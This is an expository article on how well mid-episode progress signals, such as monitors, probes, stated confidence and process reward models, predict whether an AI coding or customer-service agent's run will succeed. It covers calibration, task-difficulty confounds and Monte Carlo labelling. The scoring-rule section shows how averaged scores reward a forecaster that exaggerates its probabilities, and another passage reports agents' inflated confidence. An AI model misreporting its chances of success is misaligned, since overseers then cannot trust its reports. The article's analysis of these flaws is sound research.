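# How reliably mid-episode progress signals predict whether an AI agent's task will succeed

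## What a progress signal is supposed to predict

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It issues a command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next command. The loop may repeat dozens or hundreds of times on a single task, and usually nobody learns whether the task succeeded until the loop stops. A progress signal is any number computed from the unfinished attempt to forecast whether it will succeed. Developers want such signals because attempts cost money and many fail. Judging a signal requires knowing what it should predict, which can be defined fairly precisely.

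### One run, from first step to verdict

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) describes a public run by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The task came from a real bug report about a Python library function that returned a file path with backslashes, although its documentation promised forward slashes. The agent took 45 steps, each consisting of a tool call, such as running a shell command or editing a file, and an observation, which is the result of that call. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the bug. At step 23 it changed one line of the source code. It spent the remaining 22 steps testing, without changing the source again, and submitted a patch that resolved the task.

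Automated tests determine whether a patch resolves a task. SWE-bench Verified, the most common benchmark in this literature, contains 500 human-checked bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each comes with tests that fail on the broken code and must pass on the repaired code, plus tests that passed before and must still pass. The newest models now solve a percentage of these tasks in the low to mid 90s, according to OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained*, so the strongest agents seldom fail on this benchmark.

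A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first step to the last. A prefix is the part of the run seen so far. At step 23 of the example, it holds the bug report, 23 tool calls and 23 observations. The outcome, Y, is the benchmark's result for the run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. An observer who had the reference fix could have predicted the example's outcome at step 23, and stopping there would have saved about half the steps. Without the fix, prediction is harder, and the observer has to estimate the probability of success.

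### The probability behind the signal

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write the target of such a forecast as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | history up to step t).

A progress signal at step t is supposed to predict the continuation-success probability, q_t. If we froze a run at step t, copied its files and conversation, and had the same agent continue from there many times with fresh randomness, q_t would be the share of those continuations that succeed. Before the first step, q_t equals the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task, and at the end it is 0 or 1.

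In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of success at different points in failed SWE-bench Verified runs. They restored the files at each point by rerunning the recorded commands, then continued the run many times from there. In one run, on a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from step 5 and none of 32 from step 6. The command at step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had adopted a wrong idea about which class contained the fault. In another run, on the algebra library sympy, the chance of success fell more gradually. From step 5, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded, and from step 7, 20 of 32 did. By step 28 the measured chance was below 15 per cent with high confidence. Measuring each run this way took about 330 continuations on average. That is too much computation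 for a run still in progress, so every practical progress signal is a substitute that requires less.

The quantity a progress signal is supposed to predict depends on the agent. Shen and colleagues tested two models from the same family on the same 150 tasks, with eight attempts per task. The larger model solved 77 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none, while the smaller solved 14 on every attempt and 65 on none. The same prefix may therefore be promising for the larger model but nearly hopeless for the smaller one.

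It also depends on the environment, meaning the files, tools and servers that respond to the agent's commands, because the same command can produce a different result when repeated. Shen and colleagues had to discard about a quarter of the runs they tried to rebuild because some command printed a different value the second time.

q_t also depends on the remaining budget, which is easier to overlook. Their agents had 100 steps, so a continuation from step 90 had ten left. A low q_t there may mean that the agent is lost, or only that it has too few steps left to finish. To check this, they repeated ten of the curves with the full 100 steps available from every point. The step with the largest loss stayed within three steps of its original position in six curves and moved later in the other four. For the smaller model, it moved later in all ten. The same prefix can therefore have quite different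 q_t values under caps of 100 and 200 steps, so a forecast is incomplete without the cap.

### Why it moves, and why it has no trend

q_t rises when the agent finds useful evidence and falls when it does damage or commits to a wrong idea. It does not rise merely because more steps have gone by. Its average next value equals its present value:

E[q_(t+1) | history up to step t] = q_t.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) derives the action half of the equation above from the law of total probability. The chance of success now is the average, over the actions the agent might take next, of the chance of success after each. Averaging over the possible observations as well gives the full equation. Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of success and is about to search for the faulty file. The search has a 75% chance of finding the file, which would raise the chance of success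 to 0.7, and a 25% chance of misleading the agent, which would lower it to 0.3. The average is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before the search. If the search were more likely than that to find the file, 0.6 would have been too low to begin with.

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The property is a useful test for progress signals. A number that climbs through nearly every run, such as a count of finished sub-steps or a confidence that grows with the length of the transcript, cannot be q_t, though it may still correlate with success. When runs are grouped by outcome, q_t must fall from the pass rate to zero in the failed runs and rise from the pass rate to one in the successful runs, so the slope of either group's curve is a result of the selection. The property also requires the remaining budget to shrink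 as the run proceeds. If an evaluator refilled the budget at every step, the average would rise or stay level, because the agent would gain an extra step each time.

Even a perfect signal will sometimes be high in runs that fail. Of the runs in which q_t reaches 0.9 at some point, up to one in ten will go on to fail with no error in the forecast. A reversal, in which the outcome contradicts a strong earlier signal, counts against the signal only when reversals happen more often than its probabilities imply.

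### The substitutes, and what people do with them

Milestones and partial credit are the most literal progress signals. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) replay a coding run, test the half-finished patch, and record the share of the originally failing tests that now pass. On the backslash bug, that share would presumably have stayed at zero for 22 steps and jumped at the 23rd, although the agent's prospects were surely improving before then. Partial credit measures the work done so far rather than its likely outcome, which is what q_t measures.

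Other signals are meant to estimate the chance of success directly. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a run. A value estimate is a learned guess at the expected final reward, which equals q_t when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent can state its own confidence, or a program can read the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. A small classifier can check the model's internal activations for signs of failure. A monitor, which is a separate predictor trained on past runs with known outcomes, can follow the run from outside. The monitor in *EarlyEval* uses features such as counts of edits, errors and repeated commands.

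The most obvious use of a progress signal is to stop a run that is unlikely to succeed. A developer may also restart the run, which in Shen and colleagues' formulation makes sense when a fresh attempt on the remaining budget has a better chance than the current one. Signals can also steer a search. One variant of *TSR* (2026), a method for training agents, samples several candidate actions, plays each out to the end, and favours those whose continuations earned the highest average reward. This estimates q_t by brute force, which takes extra compute.

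Progress signals can also save computation in training. Reinforcement learning needs many practice runs per task, and *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) stopped these runs once its predictor was confident enough, then used the predicted outcome as the reward. On Tau2-Bench, a customer service simulation, this reduced training computation by up to 47.3 per cent with about the same final performance. *EarlyEval* applies the same method to evaluation, stopping a benchmark run early and recording the predicted verdict instead of the real one.

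### What a benchmark pass costs

The prices below show why that last use is appealing. Shi and colleagues collected them in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running a model through a benchmark once with the OpenHands agent.

| | Commit0 | SWT-bench | SWE-bench Verified | GAIA | SWE-bench Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 54 | 500 | 500 | 165 | 517 |
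| Cost with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $64 | $810 | $935 | $297 | $641 |
| Cost with GPT-5.5 | $300 | $460 | $760 | $122 | $1,453 |
| Cost with Claude 5 | $674 | $735 | $715 | $1,305 | $2,270 |

A single run is cheap. It costs one to two dollars on SWE-bench Verified, and even on Commit0, where the agent writes whole libraries, the most expensive model costs about $12.50 per task. The total grows because a team that changes a prompt or a tool has to run the whole set of tasks again to see whether the change helped. Evaluation is still expensive with newer models. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, reports costs between $166 and about $800 for one pass over 300 tasks, depending on the model and the software around it.

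Larger comparisons cost far more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many models on many benchmarks under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the same exercise with eight attempts per task at roughly $320,000. The paper also explains why the older way to save money, testing on fewer tasks, has helped less with agents. Single-question benchmarks can be cut a hundredfold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but agent benchmarks have been cut only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The remaining option is to spend less within each run, especially on the late steps. These tend to be the most expensive because the model may have to process the whole growing history again at every step.

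### Ranking and calibration

Two measures of forecast quality come up constantly, and they can disagree badly.

AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. For example, if two failed runs have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

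Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives each of a hundred runs an 80 per cent chance of success, about eighty should succeed. But a calibrated predictor may still fail to distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that won't. For example, one that gives every run the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

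Raghu and colleagues show that correcting a signal's probabilities can leave its ranking of runs almost unchanged. They had the model Gemma 4 31B state its confidence at each step of 201 Tau2-Bench runs. Its answers clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, which was far too high, since it succeeded in 44 per cent of the runs. A standard correction, fitted to the outcomes of other runs, turned those three values into 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47, which were roughly right. The AUROC, which measures ranking, moved by only about 0.01. The ranking is enough for someone who must abandon two runs out of ten, but a rule such as "stop below 10 per cent", or a comparison between continuing and starting afresh, requires accurate probabilities.

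### A hard task and a failing run

A predictor can still achieve a high AUROC using only the difficulty of each task, with no information about the run itself. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two bug reports from the web framework Django. One agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding on nine attempts at the first and one attempt at the second. A predictor that ignores the runs could assign a failure risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second.

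The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of these, the failure is on the hard task and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks the pair correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task, which count half. The AUROC is 0.90 over all twenty runs but exactly 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because the predictor gives those attempts the same score.

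In the notation above, this predictor reflects q_0, the pass rate at the start, but not how far q_t has since moved from it. That helps in deciding which tasks to attempt, with which model, and how many times, but not in deciding whether to stop a run in progress. A run with q_t = 0.1 on a task with a pass rate of 0.1 is going no worse than usual for that agent, and restarting it would not improve the odds. A run with q_t = 0.3 on a task with a pass rate of 0.9 has gone wrong, even though it ranks as more likely to succeed than the first run.

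## Telling a failing run from a hard task

Published monitors for agents often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used many transcripts to map the states that agents pass through, then predicted failure from a run's behaviour in those states with an AUROC of up to 0.94. A high AUROC justifies stopping runs only if it comes from comparing failed and successful runs of the same task, because the predictor in the Django example reached 0.90 with no information from any run.

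### The arithmetic of pooling

A pooled AUROC is one computed over the runs of many tasks thrown together. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split it into two parts:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross.

A_within is the within-task AUROC, which covers only pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task. A_cross covers all the other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that come from the same agent and task. If task u has P_u failed runs and N_u successful ones, then

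w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u · Σ N_u).

In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs (nine per task) compare attempts at the same task, so w is 0.18. All 18 are ties, so A_within is 0.5. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so A_cross is 0.988. Combining these gives the 0.90, as 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988.

With only two tasks, w is unusually large. Suppose a benchmark had 250 tasks like the easy one and 250 like the hard one, again with ten attempts each. The 2,500 successes and 2,500 failures would form 6.25 million pairs, of which only 4,500 would come from the same task. The pooled AUROC would still be 0.90, but w would be 0.00072. A second predictor that ranked every same-task pair correctly and did no better on the rest would have a pooled AUROC less than 0.0004 higher. The two scores would be equal to three decimal places, even though only the second predictor could tell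 failing runs from successful ones within a task.

*Web-Based Genome-Wide Association Study Identifies Two Novel Loci*, a study of Parkinson's disease, describes the same risk in genetics. If a disease is more common in some populations and a model's genetic markers also reveal ancestry, the model can appear to predict the disease when it is partly detecting ancestry.

### Repeated runs of real agents

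Measuring w requires data in which the same agent attempted each task several times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four public collections of this kind. In the table, "mixed" is the share of agent-task combinations with at least one success and one failure.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% | 0.00025 |
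| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% | 0.000034 |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% | 0.000088 |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Laguna-XS.2 runs (coding) | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 40.6% | 0.00068 |

Even in the collection with the largest w, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs compare different tasks or different agents, so the pooled AUROC is determined almost entirely by A_cross.

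Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well difficulty alone predicts failure by building a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run with that agent's failure rate on that task. On the SWE-agent runs, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, slightly above the best published pooled figure for a monitor that reads the transcripts, and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.500. It is an oracle because it needs the results of other attempts at the same task, which a team facing a new task doesn't have.

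For the pooled figure, the researchers left each run out of its own task's failure rate so that its outcome could not help predict itself. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that this precaution distorts comparisons within a task. On the easy Django task, one of the ten runs failed. Its leave-one-out failure rate is zero because the other nine runs succeeded, while each successful run has a rate of 1/9 because one of its other nine runs failed. Every success therefore gets a higher predicted risk than the failure, and the within-task AUROC is 0 when it should be 0.5. The October study avoids this by using the plain task average for within-task comparisons.

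When a collection includes several models, some of the cross-pair accuracy could come from recognising weak models rather than hard tasks. This effect was small on LiveClawBench, where the model's identity alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.568. The task's domain and official difficulty tier gave 0.826, and adding model identity raised that to 0.845.

Three of the four collections consist of coding tasks, so the researchers repeated the calculation on Tau2-Bench, the customer service simulation, using 10,832 runs in four domains. There, w was still tiny, ranging from 0.00022 to 0.0016. A predictor using each task's observed failure rate had pooled AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.976.

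Those last figures are too high, because each rate includes the run being predicted and there were only about four runs per combination of agent and task. Even if every task had the same true pass rate of one half, four attempts each would produce an AUROC of about 0.77 this way by chance. The leave-one-out version is more trustworthy. Across groups of runs separated by domain, model and agent configuration, its median AUROC was 0.855, with a range of 0.752 to 0.901. That is lower than 0.95 but within the range of published monitors.

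Within-task AUROC is undefined for a task that the agent always solves or never solves, and most tasks in these collections are of that kind. The share of tasks with both outcomes also depends on the number of attempts. If the agent's true pass rate on a task is q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, that chance is about 19 per cent with four attempts and 40 per cent with ten. Evenly split tasks also count for more in the average, because five successes and five failures make 25 pairs, while nine and one make only nine. The measure therefore mostly describes tasks of middling difficulty for the agent, where the outcome is most uncertain at the start and a monitor has the most to add.

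### What is predictable before the first step

The difficulty oracle needs past attempts, but a fair amount of difficulty is predictable without them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, to coding agents. Each agent has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

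An agent with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance of solving one of difficulty 2. The researchers estimated abilities and difficulties from public leaderboards, then trained a simple regression to predict a task's difficulty from its bug report, repository, tests and reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of training, the AUROC was 0.841.

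That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it relies on the tests and the reference solution, which are available to whoever runs a benchmark but not to someone giving an agent a new bug. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC was 0.786. The pairs also include strong and weak agents, so some of the accuracy comes from knowing which agents are good. A baseline that used each agent's average success rate as its prediction for every task reached 0.718.

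Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show how much this can distort the result. In the model above, a successful run by agent a on task t outranks a failed run by agent a′ on task t′ when θ_a − θ_a′ is greater than β_t − β_t′. If the predictor gives every task the same difficulty, β_t − β_t′ is zero and the AUROC measures only the differences between agents. On 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, this predictor scored 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, even though this second predictor can't distinguish tasks within a benchmark.

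Their own predictor used features such as the uncertainty of several language models when reading a worked attempt at the task. They measured its rank correlation within each benchmark, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It scored 0.399 after training on other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of its training. Ge and colleagues also found weaker results on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their best AUROC on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, was 0.696.

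Results for a single agent are lower too, since there are no differences between agents to exploit. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models inspect the code for 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The AUROCs were 0.53, 0.62 and 0.64, with wide error bars. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did about as well on the SWE-rebench runs, all by one model, getting 0.616 with a lightweight text classifier that used the words of the bug report and the name of the repository. Difficulty is predictable in advance, but for one agent on a new benchmark the AUROC is probably closer to 0.6 or 0.7 than to 0.84.

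A team deciding which tasks to spend its budget on is comparing tasks with each other, so pooled AUROC is the right measure, provided it is calculated separately for each agent. In replays of recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved far more tasks by choosing tasks this way than by stopping runs early.

### The same confound in reasoning traces

The same problem arises in research on reasoning models. Several papers report that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can predict from the first few words of reasoning whether the final answer will be right, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut tested how much of this performance could be due to the difficulty of the question.

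The first test used 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut predicted each solution's correctness from the correctness of the other solutions to the same problem, without reading any text. The predictor reached 0.873, even though it had only one other solution to use for 92 per cent of the problems.

In the second test, Bulut rebuilt one of the published probes on a smaller model, with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. Four tokens into the reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), the probe's AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496 (95 per cent interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to token 512. Even the pooled AUROC fell to about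 0.55 by token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the early activations still carry information about the question, which fades as the model writes.

The original experiment could not have shown this because it had only one attempt per problem. With no same-problem pairs, w is zero and the pooled AUROC has no within-problem part. A researcher can still check whether the signal improves on a predictor that uses only the question. Bulut did this for two other models, and adding early activation and uncertainty features raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 17 held-out problems, the interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, too wide to rule out a useful effect.

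Some early signals do carry information about the attempt itself, not just the difficulty of the task. Probes trained to find such a signal found it in three of Bulut's 22 problems, and in two of those three the failed attempts were much shorter because the model had answered almost without reasoning. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a small model that runs the same layers several times for each token. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same logic question, a probe on the first 48 tokens scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time. That result rests on 73 pairs, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive. Both cases are good reasons to measure within-task accuracy rather than assume it is zero.

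### Checkpoints that leak the run's length

Comparisons between runs of the same task also need checkpoints that can be identified while a run is in progress. Many studies measure a signal at a fraction of the finished run. *Last Step Matters* (2026), for example, compares signals at 50 per cent of the run, and Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Nobody can identify these points during a live run, because its final length is still unknown.

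A checkpoint set at a percentage of a run's final length can reveal the outcome. Suppose two runs look identical for their first ten turns, but one succeeds at turn 40 and the other continues until a cap stops it at turn 100. A checkpoint at 25 per cent gives the predictor ten turns of the successful run and 25 turns of the failed one. Multiplying the number of turns by four gives the final length, which reveals whether the run succeeded. Cutting both runs at turn ten would remove this clue because the two prefixes would be identical.

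Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the leak by rebuilding the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had an AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. It scored 0.630 at 25 per cent of the run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same number of turns visible on average. The final length alone scored 0.614. Removing access to the future length eliminated about half of the apparent signal above chance at the 25 per cent checkpoint.

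The link between run length and failure also depends on whether runs are compared across tasks or within one task. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 coding agents and confirmed the common finding that failed runs are longer, but hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took about 10 per cent more steps on average than the failing ones. A rule that treats a long run as a bad sign would partly be detecting hard tasks, and on a given task it could penalise the more thorough agent.

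### Runs that end before the checkpoint

Fixed checkpoints remove the leak, but they exclude runs that have already ended. In the SWE-agent collection, 79,929 runs were available at turn 2 but only 35,554 at turn 20, and the number of agent-task combinations with both successful and failed runs fell from 926 to 620.

Over the same stretch, the within-task AUROC of a predictor trained on the transcripts rose from 0.517 to 0.653. Failing runs may become easier to recognise as they go on, or the runs that last 20 turns may be easier to tell apart throughout, perhaps because the quick successes and quick failures have gone. To separate the two explanations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that reached turn ten and measured the AUROC for this fixed group at each turn up to that point. It rose from 0.509 at turn one to 0.598 at turn ten. Failing runs therefore do become easier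 to recognise over the first ten turns, but there is no such check for the further rise to turn 20.

A fixed group of runs is useful for studying how a signal develops, but it doesn't show how accurate a monitor would be in use, because nobody knows at turn one which runs will reach turn ten. The practical accuracy at a given turn is the accuracy over all runs still going at that turn, and it should be reported with the number of those runs.

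Drop-out also affects calibration. If 60 of 100 runs at step 10 will succeed, an agent that always states a 60 per cent chance is well calibrated at that step. But if only 30 runs remain by step 40, mostly the troubled ones, and six of them will succeed, the same forecast is now 40 points too high. Averaged over all 130 forecasts, the success rate is 51 per cent, so the error appears to be only nine points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in runs of up to 50 steps by four models, combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late. It also found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

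### When the probability itself matters

A rule such as "stop below 10 per cent" requires accurate probabilities, and a signal can rank runs of the same task well at a fixed turn without providing them. Evaluating the probabilities takes a different kind of score from evaluating the ranking.

Raghu and colleagues propose the Trajectory Proper Score, or TPS. For a completed run with T steps, forecasts F_1 to F_T and outcome Y, it is a weighted average of a score at each step:

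TPS = Σ a_t · S(F_t, Y).

The weights a_t are positive and add up to one. By default they decline steadily, so early forecasts count most. A four-step run, for example, has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. S is usually the log score, which is log F_t if the run succeeds and log(1 − F_t) if it fails. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

With this score, a forecaster does best by reporting its honest probability. If the true chance of success is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals q. For a run with a 60 per cent chance of success, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of −0.67, compared with −0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and −0.98 for 0.9. Every step has a positive weight, so the expected total is highest only if the forecaster reports q_t, the continuation-success probability, at every step.

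Simpler scores for whole runs lack this property. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) scores a run by its last forecast, or by the average or minimum of its forecasts. Raghu and colleagues show how averaging can favour a dishonest forecaster. For example, if a run starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, which then moves to either 70 or 30 per cent, honest forecasts average 60 or 40 per cent. A forecaster that exaggerates the second step to 90 or 10 per cent averages 70 or 30 per cent, which matches the true chances after that step and therefore scores better. If only the last forecast counts, the earlier ones can be anything without affecting the score.

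The TPS also penalizes overconfidence, which the AUROC misses. Correcting the model's inflated confidence on Tau2-Bench barely changed the AUROC but improved the TPS by 5.67 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), or 43 standard errors. The confidence scored 5.66 nats worse than a constant forecast at the average success rate before the correction and 0.008 nats better afterwards. The correction fixed the scale of the probabilities, but they contained little information, since they barely beat the constant forecast.

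The direction of the result is solid, but the size of the improvement deserves some caution because the 5.67 may be partly a product of the log score. With 44 per cent of runs succeeding, always forecasting 0.95 would score only about one nat worse than always forecasting the average success rate. Most of the gap must therefore come from failed runs in which the model's forecast was 1.00. That forecast gives failure a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a program has to replace 1.00 with something slightly lower, and the result depends heavily on the replacement. Squared error avoids this problem and still favours forecasting the average success rate, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.51 for always forecasting 0.95.

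The default weights also bring back the leak from run length, because they depend on how long the run turns out to be. The proof that honest forecasts score best assumes weights fixed in advance. Suppose successful runs take two steps, failed runs take four, and half of all runs succeed. The first forecast then has a weight of 0.67 if the run succeeds and 0.40 if it fails, so the best-scoring forecast is 0.625 rather than the honest 0.5. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and apply the theorem separately to runs of each length. Weights that depend only on the step number would remove the distortion.

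Log loss rewards honest probabilities, but it doesn't remove the effect of task difficulty either. It is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. On LiveClawBench, a constant forecast would have a log loss of about 0.68. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor given only the current run's transcript scored 0.606, while one given only the results of the same model's other attempts at the task scored 0.350. Combining the two scored 0.340, so the full transcript added almost nothing to the accuracy of the probabilities once the task's history was available.

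## Process reward models and learned value estimates

Measuring the continuation-success probability directly takes hundreds of continuations per run, so developers train a second model to estimate it from the transcript. Training that model requires a target at every step, but a benchmark provides only one result, at the end of the run. Researchers have constructed the missing targets in several ways, most of which produce something other than q_t.

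### Step labels from people

The most direct way to assess a step is to ask people whether it was good. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects the mistake. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1 per cent of steps. They could consult labels suggested by three language models, but a separate group that labelled 100 runs without these suggestions still matched the original labels on 84 per cent of steps.

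Like partial credit, these labels describe the work done so far, and a run can be mostly good work and still fail. The table shows the share of steps that the experts marked correct.

| | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (web research) | BFCL (tool calls) | Tau2-Bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 25.5% | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.3% |
| Successful runs | 82.3% | 80.9% | 91.8% | 89.3% |

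On Tau2-Bench, the first error tends to come late, often when the agent breaks a company policy or misreads a new request from the customer. Until then, even a model that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would flag no errors. Of the five agents, the one with the lowest success rate still had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

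### Counting successful continuations

A Monte Carlo estimate aims at q_t itself. An agent continues N times from the same prefix, K of the continuations succeed, and the label is K/N. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, give the usual training loss for a predicted value r:

loss = −[(K/N) log r + (1 − K/N) log(1 − r)].

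The average loss is lowest when r equals the true chance of success. The method needs an automatic check of the outcome, a way to resume from the prefix, and a lot of computation, but no human judgement.

The estimate is right on average but noisy. Its standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N), so at a true value of 0.5, eight continuations give √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. About 29 per cent of such estimates would be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher.

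Comparing two steps is harder because both estimates are noisy. When both values are near 0.5 and each is estimated from N continuations, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/N). For a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, N must be 0.5/0.025², or 800. Even then, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 four times in five would take nearly 1,600 continuations per step. If a full run on one SWE-bench Verified task costs one to two dollars, 800 continuations of half that length would cost several hundred dollars per step.

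A model trained on many noisy labels can average out much of the error if the labels are right on average, but some labels in use are biased. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe a common variant that labels a step 1 if any continuation from it succeeds and 0 otherwise. With the 16 continuations they used, the expected label is 1 − (1 − q)^16, where q is the chance that a single continuation succeeds. That is 0.56 when q is 5 per cent and 0.81 when q is 10 per cent. A model trained on these labels can learn to recognise hopeless positions, but it will also give high scores to many positions from which the agent usually fails.

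### Why agents make the counting harder

A partial mathematics solution is text, so anyone can copy it and ask a model to finish it. A partly completed agent run also includes the state of the files, programs and servers the agent has been using. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, call an environment non-serializable if nobody can save its state at an arbitrary point and restore it later. They count Docker containers, the isolated systems in which coding agents commonly work, as non-serializable. An existing checkpoint tool for Docker does not reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes.

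The alternative is to rerun the recorded commands in a fresh container, as Shen and colleagues did. This repeats every compilation and test, and the result may differ because commands can depend on the clock, the order in which processes run, or outside systems. Rerunning also can't undo effects outside the container, such as a sent email, so Monte Carlo estimates for an agent that writes to customers require simulated customers.

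Long runs take far more work to label. If each continuation takes as many steps as the original run had left, labelling every step of a T-step run with N continuations per step takes N × T(T − 1)/2 further steps. With eight continuations per step, that is 80 steps for a five-step run and 7,920 for the 45-step run on the backslash bug. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, note that tool-using runs also spend compute reprocessing their growing history and time waiting on their tools.

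This is probably why much of the published work uses small simulators. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) computed Monte Carlo values in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. *AgentRM* (2025) used ALFWorld, the simulated online shop WebShop and a simulated science laboratory, and arranged the continuations as a tree to avoid re-exploring the same openings.

A developer can label each prefix with the outcome of the run it came from, without restoring any earlier state. This single-continuation Monte Carlo estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 0.5 when the true value is 0.5, so learning from these labels takes a great many runs. Zainullina and colleagues collected 80,000 completed runs to train their critics, which are models that estimate the expected final reward after a proposed action.

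### Learning from later estimates

Temporal-difference learning reduces the noise by using the model's own later estimates as part of the label for earlier steps. Xi and colleagues train AgentPRM in this way. Let M_t be the model's current estimate of success after step t, and let δ_t = M_t − M_(t−1) be its change. If the only reward comes at the end and later rewards are not discounted, generalized advantage estimation adds up the present and future changes with shrinking weights:

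A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The training target for step t is M_(t−1) + A_t, and the target for the last step is the actual outcome. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

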